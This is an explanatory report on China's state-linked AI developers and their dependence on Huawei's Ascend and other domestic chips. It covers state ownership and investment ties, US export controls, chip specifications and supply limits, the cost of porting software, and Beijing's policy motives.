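# China's state-linked AI developers and domestic AI chips: dependence, self-reliance and safety oversight

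## The developers, the chips and the terms needed

Large AI models run on specialized chips, and the leading supplier is Nvidia, a US company. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips Nvidia and its rivals may sell to China. Chinese companies also design their own. The most prominent is Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. By late 2026 Chinese developers were training some of their models on Chinese hardware and running many more on it. Some of these developers are state-owned, others receive state funding or work with the state, and many publish their models for anyone to download.

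It matters how far China still depends on foreign chips, and who could test, track or regulate a model that runs on chips no Western government or company controls. Both questions are easy to get wrong because people use "state-backed" and "domestic" for several quite different situations.

### Four degrees of state link

A state-linked developer is an AI developer that the Chinese state owns, funds, invests in or directs to a documented degree. Such a link is weaker than control, which would mean that officials can make the developer take a specific action, such as training on a given chip, holding back a model or handing over its test results. Public documents usually establish a link but not control.

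Ownership is the closest tie between the state and a developer. China Telecom, a major phone and internet carrier, trained its Xing 4 model on 8,192 Huawei chips. Its *Annual Report 2023* lists China Telecommunications Corporation, a state-owned group, as the controlling shareholder. Its *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report* includes the company's Xingchen large-model system in a top-ten list of "National Mega-Projects" by enterprises that the central government owns. In an August 2026 filing, China Telecom reported that the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees such enterprises, had given an A grade to cloud-computing work the company leads. As owner, the state can presumably set targets and replace managers, but these documents don't show who chose Huawei chips for Xing 4 or who decides which tests a model must pass before release. China Telecom runs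 a large cloud business, so it could have chosen the chips for commercial reasons.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed research institute. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science and technology commission and its Haidian District launched the academy in November 2018. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from Stanford University's DigiChina, instead names the national science ministry and the Beijing government as founders, and describes a coalition of academic and private-sector leaders around them. In both accounts, government set up the academy. Political attention has lasted. The mayor, who is also a deputy secretary of the city's Communist Party committee, addressed the academy's conference in June 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). This evidence reveals little about who picks the research projects. Budgets and appointment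 rules would be better evidence.

Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, is a company with state investors, and here the record is unusually detailed because Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The GitHub user saranormous posted an unofficial English translation of the prospectus. It records that Beijing's municipal AI fund put in 200 million yuan in November 2024. More followed:

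- In March 2025 Zhipu raised over 1 billion yuan from investors that included state-owned groups in Hangzhou and Zhuhai and a high-tech zone in Chengdu, as Caixin Global (2025) reported.
- In July 2025 two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, added 1 billion yuan, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025).
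- At the listing itself, CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, counted Beijing state capital among the eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before trading starts.

The sums look large, but the stakes can be small. From the share counts in the prospectus, the Beijing fund's purchase of November 2024 works out at about 1.2 percent of the company before the listing. Meituan, a private delivery company, held 4.27 percent. In the same round as the Beijing fund, Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, put in slightly more than Beijing did. Zhipu's founders and their holding vehicles vote together, and shortly before the listing they held about 33 percent, which made them the controlling shareholders. So state money helped to build Zhipu, and no single state investor visible in these records owned enough to run it. (Shares are also only one channel of influence. Zhipu's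 chatbot had to go through a regulatory filing in China, as a chatbot from a company without any state investor would.)

A rule in the Federal Register (2025) put Zhipu and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations to which goods covered by US export rules may be shipped only with a licence. The government's stated reason, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), was that ten entities had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business, as Yicai Global reported in *Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. The listing is evidence of how US officials judged Zhipu's work, not that the Chinese state directs the company.

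Huawei, a private company that works with state priorities, has the loosest kind of state tie. The state has helped it in at least one documented case. When US sanctions threatened its phone brand Honor, Huawei sold the brand to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes Huawei and China Telecom staff adjusting a model's design to suit Huawei's Ascend chips. It also reports that DeepSeek, another private company, published its code for running models on those chips. This is good evidence of cooperation, but it can be explained without an order from Beijing, because Huawei sells the chips and profits when more models run on them.

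### Chips, models and the cost of training

An accelerator is a chip built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplications and additions that make up most of the work inside an AI model. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units), and Huawei's are called NPUs (neural processing units). In this report, a domestic chip is an accelerator that a Chinese company designed, even if some parts or manufacturing tools came from abroad. A layer of software connects AI programs to the chip. Nvidia's is called CUDA, and Huawei's is called CANN. Engineers who have tuned a program for CUDA usually have to rework parts of it before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips.

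A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model responds to an input. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In pre-training, the most demanding stage, the model learns basic patterns from massive amounts of data. Post-training is less demanding and teaches the model to follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

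An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download and run them. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall copies or know who runs them or on which chips.

Many recent Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. The parameters used for each token are called active parameters. According to Chi and Xu, China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

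Active parameters matter because they set most of the computing bill. A common estimate for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. As a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much, so four more. Inference needs only the forward pass, about two operations per active parameter per token.

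Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations. An accelerator that could do 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and achieved 30 percent of that during training, would need a little over six years. Engineers call this percentage the utilisation. A thousand such chips would finish in about two days and eight hours if they kept the same utilisation, which is not guaranteed, because chips that work together spend time waiting for each other's results.

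This rough estimate leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and most of post-training, and it undercounts the arithmetic needed to process very long texts. It also doesn't cover memory. A model with all 285 billion parameters active would need about 17 times the arithmetic of Xing4.1-Preview for the same number of tokens, but both models must keep all 285 billion parameters in memory. MoE therefore saves much more computing than memory. This limits how much it helps China, because US restrictions include the fast memory that accelerators use.

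### What "runs on Chinese chips" can mean

Companies and newspapers use this phrase, and others like it, for four different achievements:

- **Pre-trained on them.** The developer carried out the first and largest stage on Chinese chips. Thousands of accelerators have to work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can stall the others.
- **Post-trained on them.** The developer took a pre-trained model and refined it on Chinese chips. The original pre-training may have used Nvidia hardware.
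- **Validated on them.** Engineers loaded the finished model onto a Chinese chip and checked that it runs and gives acceptable answers. This can be quick. BAAI's FlagOS software supports 35 chips from 21 makers, and Chi and Xu report that it can adapt a new model to 12 chips within a day.
- **Served on them.** A company answers its users' requests from Chinese chips, day after day, at a cost it can bear.

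A model can use different chips at different stages. A developer might pre-train it on Nvidia chips, post-train it on Huawei's, and serve it on both. An announcement on release day that a model "supports" a Chinese chip normally means only that the model has been validated on that chip.

The distinction also explains how two seemingly conflicting reports can both be right. In June 2026 Shen wrote that Chinese chips were already widely used for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. That same month, according to Chi and Xu, Meituan completed the full training of its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. They add that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed pre-training its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, and that China Telecom did the same with Xing4.1-Preview, released in early December. Pre-training on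 Chinese chips at scale has therefore happened, but the number of chips used doesn't show whether any of the resulting models is among China's best.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to December 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators and of certain chipmaking equipment. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the strategy as a cascade that blocks the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components of those tools. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. According to the Congressional Research Service, DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS changed its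 thresholds to include a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which meant that the A800 and H800 were restricted too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fewer cores but has fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that suits inference. In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM exports to all of China and added 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List.

In 2025 the US both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In January BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not open weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, including its planned limits on Chinese use of computing centres in other countries. The US returned to that subject in November 2026 with a rule on rented computing. Also in May 2025, BIS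 warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls. That spring the US also began requiring a licence for the H20, probably in April, the date given by Caixin Global (2025). A table by the Congressional Research Service gives May, but the Service also cites an Nvidia filing of 9 April. By August the US had approved H20 sales again, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. But China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20, and in September it effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, for a 25 percent payment to the US government. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to export the H200 to China with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice, according to the Congressional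 Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption with case-by-case review.

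## Huawei's Ascend chips and how many can be made

Chinese developers who can't get the Nvidia chips they want can turn to Huawei. Huawei's Ascend chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, but engineers have learned to design models and data centres around these weaknesses. Supply is a harder problem, because Huawei depends on a factory that lacks the best tools and on memory that Chinese companies can barely make.

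### Inside an Ascend chip

An Ascend chip does most of its arithmetic in small processors called AI Cores. Each core in the 910B and 910C has one matrix unit, which Huawei calls the Cube, and two vector units. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend chips, reports that the 910B2, one of several versions of the 910B, has 24 cores.

The Cube can multiply one 16×16 block of numbers by another in a single clock cycle, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026). Each of the 256 numbers in the result takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, for a total of 8,192 operations per cycle. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) puts the older 32-core 910A at 256 trillion operations per second, which implies a clock speed of just under a billion cycles per second.

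The vector units do the rest of the arithmetic. They apply the same operation to every number in a list, for example rescaling them all to a standard range. They are more flexible than the Cube but have a lower peak speed, and *Ascend to Science* (2026) adds that the limits of the memory system are more likely to slow this work.

Models alternate rapidly between the two kinds of unit. In attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token counts, the Cube computes a score for each earlier token, the vector units turn the scores into proportions, and the Cube uses those proportions to combine information from the tokens. Each hand-over is slow on the 910C. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up attention on Ascend, explains that the Cube and vector units have separate memories and can exchange data only through a shared cache or the chip's main memory.

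That main memory is HBM, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Its speed matters most when a model writes its answer, because the chip has to read the active parameters again for every token. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip does one operation for each byte it reads. The 910C can do about 235 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with a single user the Cube would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Serving a few hundred users at once helps because they can share one reading of the parameters, but each user also has a KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, which can't be shared.

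These constraints favour models with fewer, wider layers, which give the Cube larger multiplications and the vector units fewer interruptions. They also favour sparse attention, which reads less memory because the model uses only selected earlier tokens. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) gives both reasons for the Xing 4 model's design.

The 910C's balance between arithmetic and bandwidth is ordinary compared with Nvidia's H100, which can do about 295 operations per byte, and H200, which can do about 206. The 910C has less arithmetic capacity and less bandwidth than either, but the slow hand-over between its Cube and vector units looks like the more distinctive problem.

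### Ascend and Nvidia compared

The rates below are peak rates, in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations per second. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. A chip typically runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so only rates for numbers of the same length are comparable.

Some of the Ascend entries are inferences. The 910C is a package of two dies (pieces of silicon), each with the same number of cores as a 910B2, so the 910B row lists half the 910C's figures. For the 950DT, Converge Digest reports that Huawei planned a cluster of 64 supernodes with a total of 524 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. At 8,192 chips per supernode, that is 1 quadrillion operations per second per chip. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT's bandwidth as 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times its predecessor's, which implies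 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT. The remaining figures are the manufacturers' own.

| Chip | Peak rate | Memory | Bandwidth | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 0.38 (16-bit) | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2023 | *ENEC*, *AMLA* |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 (16-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 | Nvidia |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.75 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 2024–25 | Huawei, *AMLA* |
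| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 (16-bit) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 | Nvidia |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2026 | Huawei, Converge Digest, ServerNews |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4.5 (8-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 | Nvidia |
| Ascend 960DT | 2.0 (8-bit) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | planned, early 2027 | ServerNews |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 17 (8-bit) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | planned, late 2026 | Nvidia |

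The gap between single Huawei and Nvidia chips has grown, at least in arithmetic speed. Huawei's 910C has about three quarters of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, the 950DT has less than a quarter of the B300's, and the 960DT has about an eighth of Rubin's. Huawei has done better on memory. The 910C has about two thirds of the H200's memory bandwidth, the 950DT has half of the B300's, and the 960DT should reach 44 percent of Rubin's and match its memory capacity.

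The 950DT may be slower than the 910C on 16-bit numbers. If the usual halving applies, its 16-bit rate is about 0.5 quadrillion operations per second, against 0.75 quadrillion for the 910C. It adds bandwidth and support for shorter number formats.

Huawei now sells each generation in two versions. The DT chips are for training and for generating answers, which need fast memory. The PR chips are for recommendation systems and for processing the user's prompt. A model processes many prompt tokens at once, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory, and cheaper memory is enough. The planned 960PR has a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, but the same 8-bit computing speed and twice the 4-bit speed.

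### Supernodes and what they cost

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its supernodes, sold as SuperPoDs, link many accelerators so tightly that they work almost as one machine. In explaining this approach, Huawei said in 2025 that it aimed to meet China's computing needs with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland".

The fast links between chips matter a great deal for mixture-of-experts models. These models are often too big for one chip, so engineers spread the experts across many. In every layer, each token's data has to go to the chips that hold its experts and back. Over an ordinary data-centre network, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

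Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode links 384 Ascend 910C chips through one network and connects them to outside machines through another. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each die has seven high-speed transceivers for the first network and a separate interface for the second. Together the chips can do about 290 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 1.6 times as many as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack of the same period.

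The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as that Nvidia rack. It therefore uses more than twice as much energy per operation. China may have enough electricity for this. Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud* quotes Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as arguing that electricity limits AI in the United States but not in China, which generates more than the United States, Japan and Russia combined. Even with a national surplus, however, data centres have to pay for the extra power, and the supernode also needs more cooling and floor space.

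Its much larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, holds 8,192 chips in 128 racks and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Huawei advertised it as having 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, which has 72 GPUs. Huawei therefore needs about 114 times as many chips to reach that figure.

Copper cables carry such fast signals only a few metres, so a machine that fills a hall needs optical links. These require thousands of components that convert electrical signals to light and back, which use power and can fail. Huawei's UnifiedBus, the protocol that its chips use to exchange data, is meant to keep these connections fast and reliable over long distances, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event*. Other Chinese companies have followed Huawei, including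 the server makers Sugon and Lenovo, which also showed supernodes at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 (China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026)).

### The announcements of September 2026

At its annual conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960PR should follow in the third quarter of that year, the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says that each generation will have double the computing power of the one before. ServerNews lists similar figures, with the 8-bit rate rising by a factor of 1.8 from the 960 to the 970 and doubling from the 970 to the 980.

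The 960 also gets a new supernode that uses near-packaged optics, in which optical converters sit right next to the processors. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports that Huawei designed the supernode for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. According to ServerNews, the optics can link up to 4,096 chips, which would have about 1,180 terabytes of memory in total. That is enough memory to hold the parameters of a model that size and the values that the training program keeps alongside them, which take up around 160 terabytes. In 2025 Huawei had planned a 960 supernode with 15,488 chips, almost four times as many.

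Two other developments address Huawei's manufacturing problem directly. The first is LogicFolding, a technique for improving chips without the most advanced factory equipment. Huawei has published little that would let outsiders judge it, but has described the general idea behind its chip work. Chipmakers have for decades made chips faster by shrinking transistors, and Huawei proposes to shorten the time signals take instead, which it calls the "Tau law" (凤凰网's *深耕韬定律芯片 华为首次提出智能世界十大关键命题* (2026)). The second is memory that Huawei designed itself, which it first used in its Ascend 950 accelerators. The Straits Times notes that the company has said little about how it produces this memory.

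### Who makes the processors and the memory

Huawei designs its Ascend processors but relies on other companies to manufacture them. Its main supplier is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which makes Ascend dies on a 7-nanometre-class process, several generations behind the one Nvidia uses. Much more advanced processes normally require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses ASML's older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which adds cost and another chance of a defect.

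Huawei's output therefore depends heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips had reached about 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. A silicon wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size. At 40 percent yield, 32 of them work, enough for sixteen 910Cs, which use two dies each. Some of those chips fail when the factory joins the dies and the memory. If a quarter fail, twelve finished chips remain. At 60 percent yield there would be eighteen, so Huawei could raise its output by half without using more wafers.

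TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, made many of the dies for an intermediary before cutting off the supply in 2024. Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, put the total at more than 2 million, enough for a million 910Cs. So some accelerators described as domestic contain Taiwanese silicon, and output figures from 2024 and 2025 partly reflect how fast Huawei used up its stock of these dies.

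Memory is now probably the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and US rules bar the three big suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, from selling it to China. Chinese memory companies had a record year in 2026, but none was yet making HBM in volume in late November, according to Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not said who made it.

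In November 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The report, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), relies on unnamed sources, including smugglers and Huawei customers, and has no figures for how much memory enters China illegally. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. One broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. If prices have risen that much, memory is very scarce.

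The report doesn't necessarily contradict Huawei's talk of in-house memory. Designing memory is different from manufacturing it by the million, so Huawei could be short of its own product and using Korean stacks to fill the gap. Huawei does have a serious design effort, and in February 2027 it is due to present an HBM design with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as the current HBM4 standard, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026).

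### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, and outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. The low figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year but didn't explain how he reached that number. The high figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which based its estimate on the supply chain and included chips built from stockpiled TSMC dies. Those dies probably account for much of the gap, since Kessler was talking about production capacity. Both sources also had a reason to lean the way they did, because a low estimate supports the case that export controls work, and SemiAnalysis was arguing that the controls had gaps.

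For 2026 the plausible range is about 250,000 to 800,000 chips, counted as 910Cs. Both ends are forecasts from September 2025:

- Bloomberg, citing people who knew Huawei's plans, reported a target of 600,000 910Cs, about double the 2025 figure, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, that would make 800,000.
- SemiAnalysis started from memory. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs once foreign stocks had run out.

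Downing's finding suggests that even the CXMT forecast was too optimistic. If so, Huawei's 2026 output depended mostly on stockpiled or smuggled memory and on its own HBM of unknown origin, and the range could be too high or too low.

Newer evidence shows that supply falls well short of demand, but doesn't give a total. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components, and Peddie describes a "candid admission" at the September conference that supply can't keep up. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the Straits Times. That is a fifth of a year's output at the top of the 2026 range and almost two thirds at the bottom. Huawei's planned 64-supernode Atlas 950 SuperCluster would need 524,288 chips, so the plan is better read as a description of what the network can support than as a delivery schedule.

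Chi and Xu report that Chinese data centres received about 2.008 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. That total includes all manufacturers, foreign and domestic, and a small inference card and a 950DT each count as one accelerator.

### CANN, CUDA and the cost of switching

A developer that gets Ascend chips still has to make its software run on them. Nvidia introduced its CUDA software platform in 2007, and programmers have since written a huge amount of code for it, including many thousands of kernels, the short programs that carry out one operation on the chip. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has fewer outside users. 经济参考报's *迈向智能体时代 国产AI需要何种能力底座* (2026) describes some of Huawei's software, including CANN's library of ready-made operations, as open or open-source, which lets other companies inspect and adapt it.

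Kernels take a lot of work to move from GPUs to Ascend chips because the two handle memory differently. A GPU has caches that automatically keep recently used data close to the processor. On Ascend, as *Ascend-RaBitQ* (2026) explains, the program has to manage the memory inside each core. The programmer must cut each matrix into blocks that fit and schedule when each block moves so that the Cube doesn't run out of work. A poor block size slows the kernel on Ascend, whereas on a GPU the cache may make up for it. Researchers have begun to automate this work, and *AscendCraft* (2026) presents a tool that generates Ascend kernels from a simpler intermediate language.

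Besides rewriting code, the developer must check that the model still gives the same answers, train its engineers on new tools, and often maintain two versions of its code, since many Chinese companies use both kinds of chip. Faults can appear only after the system goes into use, as one team found when it moved a safety-testing system to Huawei chips. To reduce this work, Huawei offers a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, so that a company already using vLLM can keep most of its setup.

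Several other Chinese companies also design alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is Huawei's strongest domestic rival, and Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Baidu has its Kunlun chips, Alibaba designs accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head, and Biren, a Shanghai company, specialises in GPUs. Analysts expect Chinese designs to supply 90 percent of the domestic market eventually (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Huawei's rivals do little to relieve the shortage, because they also need advanced manufacturing and HBM. Each has its own software, so a developer who buys whatever chips are available may have to port its model several times.

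BAAI's FlagOS aims to remove the need to rewrite a model's operations for each chip. Its engineers write common operations once in Triton, an open kernel language, and a compiler translates them for each supported chip. A separate library handles communication between chips. Most of a new model's operations are already written, so adapting the model takes little time.

Shared code saves the most for a company that wants an ordinary model to work on whatever hardware it has. But it can't easily exploit the peculiarities of each chip, and much of the speed on Ascend comes from doing so. DeepSeek, which has to serve very large numbers of users cheaply, wrote a separate inference framework for Huawei's chips.

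## Why Beijing wants AI to run on Chinese chips

Few Chinese developers would switch from Nvidia for commercial reasons alone, because Chinese chips are slower and porting software to them is costly. The government gives developers other reasons to switch by funding domestic chipmakers, subsidising their customers and limiting how many Nvidia chips companies may import.

### The policy measures

Some of these measures appear in published documents. Evidence for the others comes only from news reports by Reuters, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and The Information, which relied mostly on unnamed officials and company staff.

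| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2019 and 2024 | National chip fund, in three rounds of about 139, 204 and 344 billion yuan | Public company records |
| March 2024 | Shanghai's target that domestic chips make up more than half of those in new AI computing centres by 2025 | Published city plan |
| April 2024 | Subsidies from the city of Beijing for companies that buy domestic accelerators | Published city plan |
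| July 2025 | Summons of Nvidia over the security of the H20 | Published notice |
| August 2025 | Advice to companies to avoid the H20 | Press report (Bloomberg) |
| November 2025 | Ban on foreign AI chips in new data centres with state funding | Press report (Reuters) |
| November 2025 | Power bills cut by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips | Press report (Financial Times) |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Published plan |
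| July 2026 | Limited purchases of the H200, with official approval | Press report (The Information) |

The published measures mostly offer money or set goals, while most restrictions on buying are known only from press reports. Unpublished guidance is easier to reverse and gives trading partners less to challenge. It also leaves outsiders unsure how strictly officials enforce it.

The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies rather than giving them grants. It has invested in SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third round, and six big state banks also contributed.

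The fund helps to increase the supply of Chinese chips, and the data-centre rules create customers for them. According to Reuters, officials told state-funded projects that were less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case for projects further along.

The electricity subsidies address those customers' complaint about power costs. Chinese chips use about 30 to 50 percent more power than the H20 for the same output, the Financial Times reported, and the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with discounts. At the largest discount, half price, a data centre with Chinese chips would pay 65 to 75 percent of the full-rate electricity cost of doing the same work on H20s. That more than covers the extra power, but not the cost of rewriting software.

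China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and Xinhua, the state news agency, released the full text the next day. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. It intends to improve advanced manufacturing processes and develop AI chips, high-density memory and the software that goes with them. It also wants the state to buy computing services and more "independently innovated products".

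The 20 main indicators in China's 15th Five-Year Plan don't include a target for chips. An earlier industrial policy, Made in China 2025, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025. An online encyclopedia article, *15th Five-Year Plan*, puts the shortfall at roughly 50 percentage points. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Ben Murphy of Georgetown University calls the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

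Beijing's plans for computing infrastructure are more practical. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the same collection that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but can get more work out of the chips China already has. China's cloud use rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, and many scarce accelerators sit in small, separate data centres. The government therefore wants a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity.

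### The H20 and the fear of hidden controls

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device, in its H20 chip. In its notice, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and said that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature.

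Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they have no "kill switches" either, and that building such features into chips would be a gift to hackers.

The notice contained no technical finding about the H20. The lawmakers' proposal is also weak evidence of tracking in Nvidia's chips, because they would have had little reason to demand it if the chips already had it. But the worry has some basis. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Nvidia also can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden functions.

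The timing suggests that security was not the only concern. About two weeks before the summons, Nvidia announced that the US would let it sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting. When officials advised companies against the H20 in August, they discouraged its use most strongly for government and national-security work, Bloomberg reported. This is what one would expect if the security concern was at least partly genuine.

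### Other motives

Beijing's best-documented motive is to protect China against a US cut-off of supplies. In April 2018 the US banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. In 2020 new US rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's most advanced chips. Even before these events, in April 2016, President Xi Jinping had called dependence on others for core technology China's biggest hidden danger.

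More recent events have given Beijing further reasons. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long argued in Washington for continued sales to China, but even his return to the job in November 2026 after a short absence did little for Chinese customers. The economist Tan Kong Yam, interviewed in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), concluded from this that China cannot rely on the goodwill of individual American executives.

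Beijing also wants Chinese chips for security in government and the armed forces. In December 2023, Chinese ministries published procurement standards that favour "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems in government computers, which in practice means mostly Chinese ones. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that officials had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a list of approved suppliers for the public sector. There is less direct evidence about the military, and it is mixed. Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips through public tenders. The military presumably has strong reasons to avoid foreign hardware, but it also wants the best chips it can get.

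The government also wants a domestic chip industry for its own sake. Caixin Global (2025) described AI as central to the leadership's strategy for industrial modernisation. The Straits Times reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that the Chinese market could be worth 646 billion yuan by 2030. Chinese companies had many sales to win, since Nvidia still held 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, as an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues.

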